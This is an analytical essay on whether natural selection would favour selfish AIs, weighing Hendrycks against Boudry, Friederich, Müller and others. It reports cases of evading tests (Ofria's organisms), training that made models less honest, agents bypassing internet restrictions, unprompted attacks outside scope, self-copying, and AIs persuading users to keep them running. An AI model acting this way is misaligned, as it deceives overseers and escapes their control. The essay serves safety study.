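In an appendix, Hendrycks gives a stricter version of the conditions for natural selection, taken from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. Individuals with more of a trait must leave more (or less) information behind, and the trait must be part of the reason. Suppose a curt AI outsells its rivals because its maker has the largest sales force. Curtness will become more common, but selection hasn't favoured it, and it would become rare again if the same sales force switched to a politer AI. Selection therefore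 acts on friendliness only if the way an AI treats people affects how many copies it gets. It probably does to some extent, since customers notice how an assistant treats them, but the effect could favour either friendly or unfriendly AIs.

### The Price equation at work

Price's equation separates selection from everything else that alters a trait. Dividing each part by the average number of copies gives two terms:

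change in the average trait = Cov(w, z) / W + E(w × d) / W

As before, z is an AI's score on the trait, w its number of copies, W the average of w, and d the difference between its score and its copies' scores. The first term is the effect of selection, and the second is the effect of transmission, meaning any change in the trait between an AI and its copies.

Suppose three designs score 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 on a test of deference to people, an average of 0.50. The most deferential leaves one copy, the middle one leaves two, and the least deferential leaves three, so W, the average number of copies, is 2. The covariance is the average of each score times its number of copies, (0.9 + 1.0 + 0.3) / 3 or about 0.73, minus the average score times W, which is 1. That gives about −0.27, and dividing by W gives a selection term of about −0.13. The average score therefore falls from 0.50 to about 0.37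 among the six copies, even though no design has become less deferential.

Now suppose the developers retrain every copy and raise its score by 0.13. The transmission term is then +0.13, and the average stays at 0.50. The average alone would show no sign of selection, although selection is as strong as before. If the developers stopped retraining and each type kept leaving as many copies as before, the average would fall by about 0.10 in the next round. The falls would get smaller as the more deferential designs became rare, and would stop once only the least deferential design was left, unless someone produced new variants.

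The trait can also be the rate of copying itself. The selection term is then the variance in that rate divided by its average, which can't be negative. So selection alone never lowers the average rate of copying, but transmission can lower it if the copies are worse at spreading than their parents. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* argues that this effect matters much more for AI than for animals, because an AI might design a successor that has little in common with it. In the paper's simplest case, each program designs only one successor, so selection has nothing to act on and the rate of copying can even fall towards zero. The paper proves that the population will converge on the highest rate it can reach if we further assume that the rate has an upper limit and that every AI has at least some minimum chance of starting a line of descendants just like itself.

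*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models a population in which each generation meets one of two environments, and only the individuals that chose the right action for it have offspring. If the first action is right four times out of five, a lineage that always chose it would die out the first time it was wrong. The lineages that grow fastest in the long run have 80 per cent of their members choose it and 20 per cent choose the other. When the odds change, a population in the model that adapts by selection alone can take arbitrarily long to adjust if individuals with the best behaviour are rare at first. If individuals also learn and pass on what they learned, the adjustment time no longer depends on how rare those individuals were. If they also generate several variants of themselves, test them and keep the best, they adapt faster still, provided that learning is effective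 enough.

An AI population could therefore change very quickly with natural selection contributing little, because most of the change would come through transmission. This weakens the case that selection will dominate, but it doesn't make the result safe. Lo and Zhao also consider agents that test their variants against the wrong standard. Testing more variants then moves them towards the wrong behaviour faster, even as their measured performance improves. In this model, natural selection can eventually correct the population because it depends on real outcomes, though perhaps slowly. Outside the model, selection would move the population towards whatever leaves the most copies, which may not be what people want.

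### What counts as one AI

How many copies of an AI there are depends on whether we count its weights, its design or the product. A company that sells an assistant may run a million copies of its weights, which are the numbers set by training. Because these copies are identical, selection cannot favour one over another, although it can favour their weights over a rival's. The company may discard the weights after a year but reuse the design, meaning the architecture, data and training methods. The product can keep its name and customers and prosper while the company replaces everything inside it.

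An assistant's persona, the character it presents to users, can outlast any set of weights if the company trains the next model to behave the same way. A component, such as a tool or a set of instructions, can spread among rival assistants. In the abstract reprinted by The Living Library, *Evolvable AI* treats components, learning rules and deployment conditions as capable of Darwinian evolution.

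The unit of selection matters for friendliness because different units could spread for different reasons. A warm persona might spread because users like it, while developers keep whichever weights are cheapest to run. Friendly behaviour would then become more common, but the weights, which determine how the system behaves in unusual situations, would have spread because they were cheap to run.

An AI's work can also evolve without the AI itself evolving, and the two are easy to confuse. Lo and Zhao give the example of a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids, which OpenAI announced in September 2026. Roughly 10,000 agents explored different approaches, shared their findings and built on the promising results, reaching the proposed solution in about 88 hours. The search resembled evolution, but it selected among ideas about fluids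 rather than among agents. The Darwin Gödel Machine, an experimental system, is a better example of AIs evolving, because its agents modify their own code, test the results and keep the successful changes for later generations.

Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, suggests that a human and an AI could come to evolve together as a single unit of selection. Children inherit their parents' genes, and their devices could inherit the algorithms on their parents' devices, so a helpful combination of the two could pass down a family. An AI that spread only this way would do badly if its humans did badly. But a company could copy the same algorithms to a million strangers overnight, and selection through human births would be far too slow to compete.

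Hendrycks defines selfishness by counting information instead of individuals. A worker bee that dies stinging an intruder is an altruist if we count bees, but selfish if we count information, because it saves relatives that carry much of the same information. An AI that shut down to make room for its copies would be selfish in the same way. This makes the definition consistent, but it doesn't let us predict which information will spread, because that depends on what people or AIs choose to copy.

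### Chance among few designs

A variant that spreads slightly better than its rivals can still disappear through bad luck. The statistician Patrick Moran's model of 1958 shows how much this depends on the size of the population. The population always contains N individuals. At each step one of them leaves a copy, with the fitter ones more likely to do so, and one chosen at random disappears. If a single new variant has r times the fitness of the others, the chance that its descendants eventually take over is:

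chance of taking over = (1 − 1/r) / (1 − 1/r^N)

If the variant has no advantage, its chance is 1/N. The table gives the results for populations of ten and a thousand designs.

| New variant | Among 10 designs | Among 1,000 designs |
|---|---|---|
| 1% advantage | 10.5% | 0.99% |
| No advantage | 10% | 0.1% |
| 1% disadvantage | 9.6% | less than 0.0001% |

Among ten designs, a small advantage in spreading hardly matters, and a variant that spreads slightly worse than its rivals takes over almost as often as one that spreads slightly better. Among a thousand, a variant with the advantage is about ten times as likely to take over as one without it, although 99 in 100 such variants still disappear. If a hundred of them arose one after another, each with an independent chance, at least one would take over about 63 per cent of the time, compared with about 10 per cent for variants with no advantage.

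Selection is much weaker among a few foundation models than among the millions of models descended from them. If a few companies build all the most capable AIs, small differences in how well those AIs spread will probably matter less than luck and the decisions of a few executives. Larger differences can overcome these factors. A variant that spreads twice as well as its rivals takes over about half the time, even in a population of ten.

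Chance also affects a single line of descent. When a developer trains a model on its predecessor's output, the new model learns from a limited sample, so it may miss whatever the old one did rarely. Gilestro shows that a simple version of this process exactly matches the standard model of genetic drift, the random loss of variants in small populations. He compares it to rare surnames vanishing from small villages with nothing selecting against them. In one experiment, he repeatedly trained an image generator on its own output, and within fifteen generations the output fell from thirty kinds of image to one.

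Adding real data prevents this collapse, and in Gilestro's model the number of real examples matters more than their share of the total. One real example per generation preserves about two-thirds of the original diversity and ten preserve 95 per cent, however many artificial examples are added. Preserving rare things takes far more real examples, because something that appears once in 10,000 has only a 63 per cent chance of appearing in a batch of 10,000. The model covers modes of behaviour as well as facts and skills, so a line of AIs might lose a rarely used habit, such as putting people's safety first in an emergency, without any selection pressure against it. A developer could guard against this by including enough good examples of that habit in every generation's training data.

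### Faithful copying and many generations

In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, Yudkowsky (2007) raised a different objection to casual talk of evolution. Responding to a claim that selection pressure exists wherever resources are limited and competitors can pass on their characteristics, he asked how much pressure there would be.

Corporations compete, sometimes go bankrupt and occasionally spin off new ones, but a new company may not be much like its parent, because its character depends heavily on who runs it. If each generation kept half of what distinguished its parent from the average, only a sixteenth would remain after four generations, whereas if each kept 99 per cent, more than a third would remain after a hundred. DNA is copied far more accurately, with about one error per hundred million letters per generation, so a useful gene can last long enough for other genes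 to build on it.

Yudkowsky also measures selection in bits, where one bit picks one of two equally likely options. A market that eliminates all but one of 32 designs supplies five bits, whereas a complex design can take hundreds or thousands of bits to specify. On this view, people supply nearly all the bits in a corporation's design, and competition adds only a handful through bankruptcy. His requirements for building complex adaptations also include large differences in both traits and reproduction, a lasting link between the two, and frequent replacement of a large part of the population, all continuing through many rounds.

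AIs satisfy some of these requirements much better than corporations do. A computer can copy weights without error. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post was more worried about evolution in the software of tiny robots than in their hardware, because software copies itself quickly and accurately. Hendrycks answers the point about time by arguing that AIs could go through several generations in minutes. According to Yudkowsky's post, a gene with a 3 per cent advantage spreads over 768 generations. That would take about 19,000 years for people, at 25 years a generation, but less than 13 hours at one generation a minute. In a press release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Steels calls the potential speed of AI evolution "deeply alarming".

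Speed alone doesn't meet all of Yudkowsky's requirements. A program that edits itself a thousand times an hour has not been through a thousand generations of selection unless rival versions also spread at different rates and many of them disappeared. Selection must also keep favoring the same kind of AI. If companies want cheap assistants one month and careful ones the next, the effects will partly cancel out. Selection also can't act among identical copies. Yudkowsky endorsed a proposal to encrypt self-copying machines' instructions so that any error would scramble them completely instead of producing a slightly different machine. A developer could similarly refuse to run altered copies of its AI, although this wouldn't stop other people from changing any weights they already had.

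Hendrycks thinks AIs will certainly meet the three basic conditions, so he treats the strength of selection as the only open question. He expects it to be strong if AIs adapt quickly, differ widely and face intense competition, but he doesn't estimate how strong. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, call for measurable thresholds that regulators could use to judge when an AI deployment has become evolvable enough to need controls on copying and inheritance. In a passage Boudry quotes, *Evolvable AI* suggests that the critical milestone may be the point at which AIs are complex enough for evolution to make them more complex still, and that this may matter more than human-level intelligence.

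Friendliness could be lost well before that point. Yudkowsky's requirements are for building something complicated, and a commenter on his post pointed out that selection can have drastic effects without building anything. He imagined self-copying robots with a circuit that stops the copying after a while. If an error disabled the circuit in one robot, its descendants would copy themselves without limit. This takes only one round of selection. Choosing between two finished AI designs, one that cares about people and one that doesn't, likewise takes a single bit of selection, whereas evolving a scheming AI from nothing might take thousands of rounds.

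## Selection by people and selection without them

Choosing an AI that doesn't care about people over one that does may take only one bit of selection, but for now people do the choosing. Boudry and Friederich base their reply to Hendrycks on this fact. They accept that AI development meets the three conditions for natural selection, but deny that it will therefore tend to produce selfish AIs.

### More and less Darwinian processes

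Their framework comes from Peter Godfrey-Smith, who holds that an evolving population can be Darwinian to a greater or lesser degree. He places populations in a space where each dimension measures one feature. One is how faithfully individuals copy their traits to their successors. Another is how smoothly success varies with design, so that a small change in an animal usually makes a small difference to its prospects. A third is how much success depends on an individual's own features rather than on accident. Typical animal populations are close to the Darwinian corner of this space. Empires are far from it, because a successful empire conquers its neighbours but doesn't produce small empires that resemble it. Most computer viruses are also a marginal case, since the infectious ones spread but don't mutate.

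AI development differs from animal evolution in at least two ways. An animal inherits its traits from one or two parents, so lineages branch and seldom rejoin. AI companies borrow from competitors and from older products, especially when developers publish their models, so good ideas soon spread between product lines. This makes the lines more alike and leaves selection fewer differences to act on. Animals also change mostly in small steps, while engineers can discard a design and start again.

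Boudry and Friederich give most weight to whether intelligent agents direct the process. Engineers direct variation when they predict which changes will work, as aircraft designers do using physics, and they direct selection when they decide which versions to keep. Directing selection matters more, because even if all the changes were random, only the versions that suited the selectors would have successors.

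In the wild, almost any animal does better if it stays alive and gains more resources, so blind selection keeps producing animals that look after themselves. A bred animal leaves descendants by having the traits its breeder wants, and aggression may get it killed. Boudry and Friederich therefore accuse Hendrycks of changing the meaning of "natural selection" partway through his argument. He uses a minimal definition, which covers dog breeding, to show that selection acts on AI, but his conclusion about selfishness relies on what happens when nobody is choosing. Hendrycks noted the distinction in an appendix but set it aside because it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree with him about biology but think the distinction matters enormously for predicting what AIs will be like.

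The criticism is fair, but it doesn't refute Hendrycks's argument, because he also gives a reason to expect people to choose badly. He thinks companies and governments will adopt whichever AIs best help them beat their rivals, and that those AIs will tend to be deceptive and have weak moral constraints. If he is right, selfish AIs could spread even if people chose which AIs to use at every step.

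### Keepers and their animals

Biologists usually judge whether an animal is domesticated by who controls its reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated, because most of them choose their own mates. An animal that escapes and regains control of its breeding has gone feral. By this test AIs are thoroughly domesticated. OpenAI decided to build and release GPT-5, which did not emerge from competition among copies of GPT-4.

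Breeders of most dogs have favoured meekness, and a dog that attacks people is likely to die before it has puppies. Boudry and Friederich see similar pressure on chatbots. When a chatbot encourages suicide or urges a journalist to leave his wife, its maker hurries to retrain it, and some chatbots have become so cautious that customers find them dull. Berglas, who drew his own comparison with farm animals, agrees that this holds while people remain in control, but he disagrees with the optimists about what happens afterwards.

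Domestication doesn't guarantee safety. Some breeders want vicious dogs, and an army might select AIs for how well they kill. Boudry and Friederich answer that even a hostile government wants weapons that obey it rather than turn on it. That seems right, but whether governments would get obedient weapons depends on how well they can judge the AIs they select.

Müller and his co-authors doubt that the comparison with animals is very reassuring. In a passage that Boudry quotes, they point out that people bred animals and plants for traits such as fur colour, milk and the size of corn stalks, which have no bearing on whether we can control them. Developers select AIs for cognitive capacity, and our advantage in that capacity lets us control other species. Boudry replies that programmers have been selecting chess computers for greater ability for decades, and the programs are no harder to control.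 The example supports his view that ability doesn't bring a wish to escape. But a chess program can only choose moves, whereas developers now select for skill at planning and finding flaws in software, which an AI could use to escape if it came to want to.

Müller and colleagues argue that as AIs become more complex, people will be able to judge them only by their outward behaviour, which makes rare but catastrophic failures hard to find. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, accepts this but points out that breeders have always had this problem, since they selected dogs for thousands of years without knowing anything about genes. He and Friederich also mention that potato breeding sometimes produced poisonous plants when a dormant gene became active again. A farmer could recover from such a mistake by throwing out the plants.

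Testing can easily miss rare failures, which supports Müller and colleagues' view. If an AI behaves disastrously in one situation in 1,000, a tester who tries 1,000 random situations has a 37 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong. If people then use the AI a million times a day, it will fail about 1,000 times a day. Most of these failures would probably be noticed quickly, and the developer could retrain the AI, but that wouldn't help if a single failure did irreparable harm.

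### Cowen's demand for a model

The economist Tyler Cowen thought Hendrycks should have built a formal model. In Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, he noted that evolutionary biology and economics are both full of such models and that Hendrycks, by Cowen's account, put the probability of doom above 80 per cent. Cowen also criticised Hendrycks's examples. One was of a dog that pushed children into the Seine so that it could rescue them, and Cowen wondered how often that happens. He thought another, a well-known story about cobras in India, was probably false.

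He wanted any such model to include two things. The first is that people will reproduce and recommend the AIs that please them, at least early on, as they did when they preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5. He granted that some people might want ruthless AIs, but noted that few people try to hire ruthless assistants.

The other is that people can use principal-agent contracts, in which one party (the principal) pays another (the agent) to act for it but can't fully observe the agent's effort. If the agent doesn't mind risk, the principal can make the agent's pay depend entirely on results, and the agent will then work as hard as the principal wants. An agent that dislikes risk will need some guaranteed pay and will work a little less hard. Cowen expected AIs of either sort to do a fair amount of useful work, and thought people would stop investing in any that did none. This requires an AI to want something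 that people can give it and that it can't simply take, which is a reasonable assumption only while people hold most of the power.

The first point is stronger, but it leaves open what pleasing people involves. Suppose users can't tell help from flattery and choose assistants by the total of the two. One assistant scores 5 for help and 1 for flattery, another scores 4 and 4, and the last scores 3 and 6. The totals are 6, 8 and 9, so the least helpful assistant spreads fastest. If all three had flattered people equally, the most helpful would have spread fastest. By the Price equation, choice by users makes AIs more helpful only if helpfulness and the number of copies have a positive covariance. This depends on how easily developers can increase flattery compared with real help, and on how well users can tell the difference.

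Cowen's request has had some response. The mathematical theory of self-designing AIs published in April 2026 includes something like his first assumption, since people in the model decide which systems get computing power.

### Training AIs to win an audience

People have selected against their own interests before. Müller and his co-authors ask whether we controlled the plants or they controlled us when we bred sugar beet for more sugar and cannabis for more THC, the chemical that makes users high. Boudry replies that this is the familiar problem of addiction, and that the purposes involved are still those of human growers and sellers. He is right that the cannabis plant has no intentions toward us, but a friendly AI could lose out to an addictive one even if neither the AI nor any person intends to exploit anyone.

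El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what happens when developers train language models to win over an audience. "Moloch's bargain" is their name for competitive success that comes with worse behaviour. They had two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, write sales pitches for electronic goods, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. Each model wrote competing versions for each item. Another language model played 20 audience members with different biographies, who commented on the versions and chose between them. El and Zou then trained the writer on the version that most of the audience preferred. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments.

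They compared each trained model with its original on 1,024 new items for each task, and used another language model, GPT-4o, to look for falsehoods and other harmful content. The table shows some results for the second method. An untrained model would win 50 per cent of contests against itself.

| Job and model | Contests won after training | What GPT-4o looked for | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
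| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misleading claims | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misleading claims | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The models became less honest in five of the six cases, even though they were instructed to stay truthful. One sales pitch claimed that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description never mentioned. A post about a bombing gave the death toll as 80 instead of 78. El and Zou report that disinformation in social media posts rose by 188.6 per cent, from about 17 false posts in 1,024 to about 49. That is still a small share, but a company that posted millions of messages would notice the difference, as would its readers.

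Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more truthful, so gaining an audience doesn't always require deception. The results also changed when El and Zou described the simulated audience by age, sex and income instead of by biography. With this change, misleading sales claims and populist campaign rhetoric still rose, by an average of 18 and 19 per cent relative to the untrained models, but election disinformation stayed the same on average and encouragement of unsafe behaviour on social media fell slightly.

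When El and Zou asked people to compare product descriptions that Llama wrote before and after training, people preferred the trained version in 520 of 925 cases. So Llama had learned something that works on humans. But the simulated audience could not check claims, and El and Zou suggest that real customers might punish invented facts. Someone who buys a silicone case and receives a plastic one can return it and warn others, but a voter who believes a false statement about a candidate may never find out it was false.

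This training changed what each model passed on to its successor, not which models spread. Companies' assistants undergo both training and selection. If several companies train their assistants to win customers and the market rewards the most successful, selection will favor the same traits as the training.

### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Many users missed GPT-4o's warmth, and some had come to regard it as a friend. They campaigned for its return, and OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days. A few months earlier, the company had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o because it made the model flatter people too much. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

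Cowen's first point fits this well, since users were trying to preserve an AI that pleased them. The case also shows how popularity could make an AI hard to switch off without any effort on the AI's part. Boudry and Friederich observe that we could describe the genes of cocker spaniels as manipulating people by producing floppy ears, but that this would explain nothing, because we already know that people like floppy ears. The same goes for GPT-4o, which didn't need to want to survive because its users wanted to keep it.

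It's harder to say whether the users were choosing badly. Some may have depended on the model in ways that harmed them, and others may have found it better company or better at helping them write. OpenAI could overrule them and eventually did. The campaign delayed the company's decision by about six months, so the users had some influence over selection but were far from controlling it.

### Programs that played dead

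People who evolve software on purpose often get programs that score well on their tests but don't do what they wanted. Joel Lehman and colleagues collected dozens of such cases in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018). In one, researchers used an evolutionary method to repair a faulty number-sorting program, and tested whether its output was in order. The method produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed the test because it contained nothing out of order.

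A more worrying case concerned digital organisms, which are small programs that copy themselves inside a computer. The researcher Ofria wanted to study how they cope with harmful mutations, which required stopping them from getting faster at copying. Whenever a mutation occurred, he paused the system, measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it copied itself faster than its parent. The organisms' average copying speed held steady for a while and then started to rise.

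Ofria gave the organisms the same inputs in every test. They evolved to recognise those inputs and stop copying during the test, so they seemed harmless, then went back to copying quickly afterwards. He changed the test to use the same random mix of inputs as the normal environment. The organisms then evolved to perform the tasks that sped up their copying only some of the time. One that performed a task half the time had an even chance of passing, and those that passed could then outpace their rivals. He solved the problem by tracking copying speed down each family line in the normal environment and deleting any organism that was about to outpace its ancestors.

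This bears on an objection that Boudry and Friederich consider, that an intelligent AI could work out what its makers are selecting for and hide its real motives. They reply that such an AI must already be selfish, so the argument assumes what it sets out to prove. They add that for the process to count as Darwinian, deception would have to build up over many generations without the designers noticing and selecting against it. Ofria's organisms had no motives to hide, but those that happened to look slow during tests left more copies, so a kind of deception evolved without selfishness in the ordinary sense. The case does support the second part of their reply, since Ofria noticed and responded. But his first correction failed, and the one that worked relied on directly measuring the trait he cared about. Developers have no such measure of whether an AI wants the good of humanity.

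Boudry accepts that blind evolution can produce deception without any intention behind it, but thinks current language models are different. He says they produce deceptive text because they learned from human writing and continue a story in the direction it seems to be going. He also argues that once a company has released a model, its spread doesn't depend on how well it deceives people. Before release, though, if developers keep the models that pass their tests and discard the rest, a model that hides a fault will do better than one that reveals the same fault, as happened with Ofria's organisms.

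### Whether competition weakens the breeders

A careful breeder might overcome these problems by testing patiently and discarding many animals. Hendrycks expects competition to prevent AI companies from taking such care, because slower companies will lose to faster ones. Boudry and Friederich respond that some industries have become safer while competing. Airlines compete for passengers, who care about safety, and flying has become much safer as a result. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures, and the legal settlements helped bankrupt the airline. Nuclear power is now among the safest sources of energy, although critics predicted that competition would erode its safety standards.

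Boudry and Friederich discuss two limits of the comparison. Engineers can list the main ways a reactor might fail, such as a loss of coolant, but nobody can list all the ways a general-purpose AI might. Engineers also understand how reactors and aircraft work much better than they understand AIs. El and Zou point out that deceptive marketing and disinformation usually harm the public, while the company that uses the AI keeps the profits. An airline passenger, by contrast, chooses the plane and is on board if it crashes. We should therefore expect competition to favour safety much more when the harm falls on customers than when it falls on strangers.

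The recent behaviour of AI companies supports both sides. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped a pledge to pause development if it didn't have adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is close to what Hendrycks predicted, because the decision to pause now depends partly on what rivals are doing.

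OpenAI has since paused training and shelved a release, at some disadvantage to itself. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, it put a two-week pause on the training that prepares its latest models for release, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On 20 September an agent in a training run got round restrictions on its internet access, and the company announced a much broader pause covering its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It then shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after internal tests in which the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

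So a leading company can still reject a valuable model despite competition. But OpenAI had already suffered embarrassing incidents, and its tests had revealed the fault in GPT-6.1 Astra. The decision doesn't show whether the company would have caught a model that behaved well in the tests and badly elsewhere. One company's restraint also doesn't bind the others. On 30 September, two days after the news about GPT-6.1 Astra, Google announced a new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, with restricted access at first. The day before, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and three other companies had signed an accord at the White House on internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

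Boudry cites Will Rinehart's argument that companies are racing towards better alignment because they need good tools for controlling their models before they can sell them. Rinehart's evidence is that newer models score better on alignment tests. We would expect this if domestication were working, but also if models were getting better at passing tests, so it doesn't settle much by itself.

Anthropic also said in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February, as Reuters reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* (2026). People supervise this work, and the company used its own models to make the ratings, so the figure is uncertain. It suggests that AIs are taking over much of the work of producing variations, while people still decide which models to release.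 Boudry and Friederich say that even if AIs fully directed their own evolution, the process wouldn't be blind, because a superintelligence would have no reason to leave its development to chance. This seems true, but an AI that chose its own successors would choose them by its own standards, which might not favour friendliness if the AI itself weren't friendly.

### Many breeders

Müller and his co-authors also object that the comparison with domestication assumes someone is in charge. Once a company publishes a model's weights, hobbyists, competitors and criminals can all copy and alter it, and each will keep the versions that suit them. They think this looks more like ecology than farming. A company might select for docility, and the next user might then select for virality or skill at evading filters.

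Boudry replies that domestication usually worked this way. Thousands of farmers who never consulted one another produced the crops of medieval Europe, and dogs come in so many shapes because their owners wanted different things. He argues that having many breeders with different tastes makes it less likely that every AI will end up selfish. He compares any breeders who want harmful AIs to tobacco companies, which made cigarettes as addictive as they could. The harm from cigarettes came from human greed rather than blind evolution.

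He is probably right that variety makes it harder for one type to take over while people are doing the choosing. But the comparison with dogs is less reassuring if some breeders want an AI that can breed by itself. If even one of them succeeded, the others' preferences would matter much less, because the new AI wouldn't need their approval to spread.

### What selection without people would require

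Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist whom Boudry and Friederich quote, imagined an army trying to breed the ultimate soldier. It walls off a large area of jungle and fills it with millions of robots that fight for control of a factory, which the winners use to make more of themselves. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that if AIs competed like this for many generations, they would probably come to seek dominance and resist anyone who tried to switch them off. They disagree with him about how close we are to such conditions.

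Evolution among programs already happens inside sealed systems. In Tierra, a digital world where programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time, parasites evolved, and so did parasites that lived off other parasites. Selection is less natural in the more recent Darwin Gödel Machine, whose agents rewrite their own code. Boudry notes that people chose the coding tests that determine which of its agents have successors.

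To evolve in the wild, an AI would have to copy itself onto computers that its developers don't control, pay for or steal the power to run there, and avoid removal. Each copy would also have to leave more than one successor on average before defenders found it. At an average of 0.9 successors, 1,000 copies would shrink to about five after 50 generations, while at 1.1 they would grow to about 117,000. The copies would also have to differ in ways that their own copies inherited, so an AI that made only perfect copies wouldn't evolve, though it might still be very dangerous.

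In *RepliBench* (2025), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, divided self-copying into obtaining resources, getting hold of a model's weights, installing a copy on another computer and keeping it running. It concluded that the five models it tested posed no credible threat of copying themselves in the real world, but that they could do many of the separate tasks and were improving rapidly. They were weakest at some identity checks and at setting up copies that would last. A model that can do each task may still fail to complete the whole sequence. If it had a 60 per cent chance of completing each of four stages, and the chances were independent, it would complete all four in about 13 per cent of attempts, though it might be able to try again.

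Those models are now well out of date. In July 2026 Müller and colleagues cited experiments published in 2025 in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, and others published in 2026 in which they did so by exploiting weaknesses in the computers they reached. They accept that evolution did not produce this behaviour, but say that it could allow evolution to begin. In September the Institute reported on tests of a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. In 29 per cent of runs it carried out an unprompted simulated attack on targets outside its assignment, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). These simulated attacks did not involve self-copying, but the ability to break into other people's computers would be useful to an AI that needed somewhere to put its copies.

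Müller and his co-authors warn that any attempt to wipe out feral AIs would favour the ones best at evading it, unless it was completely effective. Widespread antibiotic use has favoured resistant bacteria in the same way. Boudry accepts this but expects an arms race that neither side wins, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, in which well-behaved AIs would help hunt the feral ones. He also points out that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. But computer viruses don't redesign themselves intelligently, so they may be a poor guide to what a highly capable AI could do.

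A reader of Boudry's essay suggested that feral AIs might keep some of their domesticated traits. Feral dogs, unlike wolves, are descended from pets, and they still wag their tails and would sooner lick people than bite them. A feral AI would likewise start with the traits its developers gave it. How long it kept them would depend on whether they slowed its spread, and AI generations could be far shorter than those of dogs.

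The two sides are closer on policy than in their arguments. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research reports that Müller and his co-authors want human control over the reproduction of AIs to be centralised, absolute and complete. Boudry supports their proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents, although he thinks some will probably get loose eventually, by accident or because somebody wants them to.

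## Whether selection favours AIs that cooperate with humans

If natural selection acted on AIs, with nobody choosing among them, it would weed out friendly AIs only if friendliness slowed their spread. Hendrycks expects that it would. He concludes that the most influential AIs will be selfish and will therefore have no motivation to cooperate with people. The step from selfishness to having no such motivation needs a separate argument, because an AI that is selfish in his sense could be very kind.

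### Selfish without being hostile

Lions, like the liver fluke, are selfish in Hendrycks's sense without any malice or knowledge of genes. A lioness with young cubs is less ready to mate, so male lions often kill other males' cubs and then mate with the mother. Hendrycks cites an estimate that infanticide causes a quarter of cub deaths. A lion with a gene for kindness to all cubs would have fewer cubs of his own, so the gene wouldn't last.

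Male lions often kill cubs fathered by rivals but spare their own, so selection can produce both killing and care, depending on which spreads the lion's information. Hendrycks separates selfishness from traits that people often associate with it. For example, a selfish AI might spread best by giving up some of its power to create other AIs. For simplicity, he calls an AI selfish if it is altruistic towards other AIs but not towards humans. An AI that charms its users or pleads with them not to turn it off also counts as selfish, because this makes people more likely to keep it.

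A selfish AI will harm people if harming them spreads it faster than helping them does. Hendrycks gives two main reasons to expect such harm: AIs with fewer scruples have more options, and the mechanisms that make animals help one another won't make AIs help us.

### The advantage of weaker constraints

An AI that only has to avoid getting caught can take chances that a law-abiding AI must pass up, as in Hendrycks's story of the two rules. Suppose an AI earns 10 on each job, and one job in a hundred offers a chance to make an extra 50 illegally. If the authorities catch it one time in ten, take back the 50 and fine it 300, breaking the law brings in 15 on average. Over a hundred jobs the AI earns an average of 1,015, while its law-abiding rival earns 1,000. But if 2 per cent of clients avoid it because they know it is willing to break the law, its earnings fall to about 995.

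Having more options helps an AI only if other people don't treat it differently for having them. A witness who can't lie is worth more than one who can, and a client may pay extra for an AI that can't cheat. Hendrycks's argument works best where clients can't tell which AIs are able to cheat, or where the victims of the cheating aren't clients. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* makes the point about businesses, which gain most from stealing trade secrets or deceiving regulators when the rewards are high and detection is difficult.

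### Favours returned

The biologist Martin Nowak described five mechanisms that can sustain cooperation, which *The paradox of cooperation among selfish cancer cells* lists as kin selection, direct reciprocity, indirect reciprocity, network reciprocity and group selection. Direct reciprocity is the exchange of favours between partners who keep meeting. Let c be the cost of giving help, b the benefit of receiving it, and w the chance, after each meeting, that the partners will meet again. They can expect 1/(1 − w) meetings, so two partners who always help each other gain (b − c)/(1 − w) each. A cheat who takes help once and gives none gains b, and then the partner stops helping. Helping pays better than cheating if (b − c)/(1 − w) is greater than b, which simplifies to:

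w > c/b

If helping takes 1 point from the helper and gives the recipient 5, helping earns more than cheating only when the chance of meeting again exceeds 20 per cent. At exactly 20 per cent, helping earns 4/0.8, or 5 points, the same as cheating.

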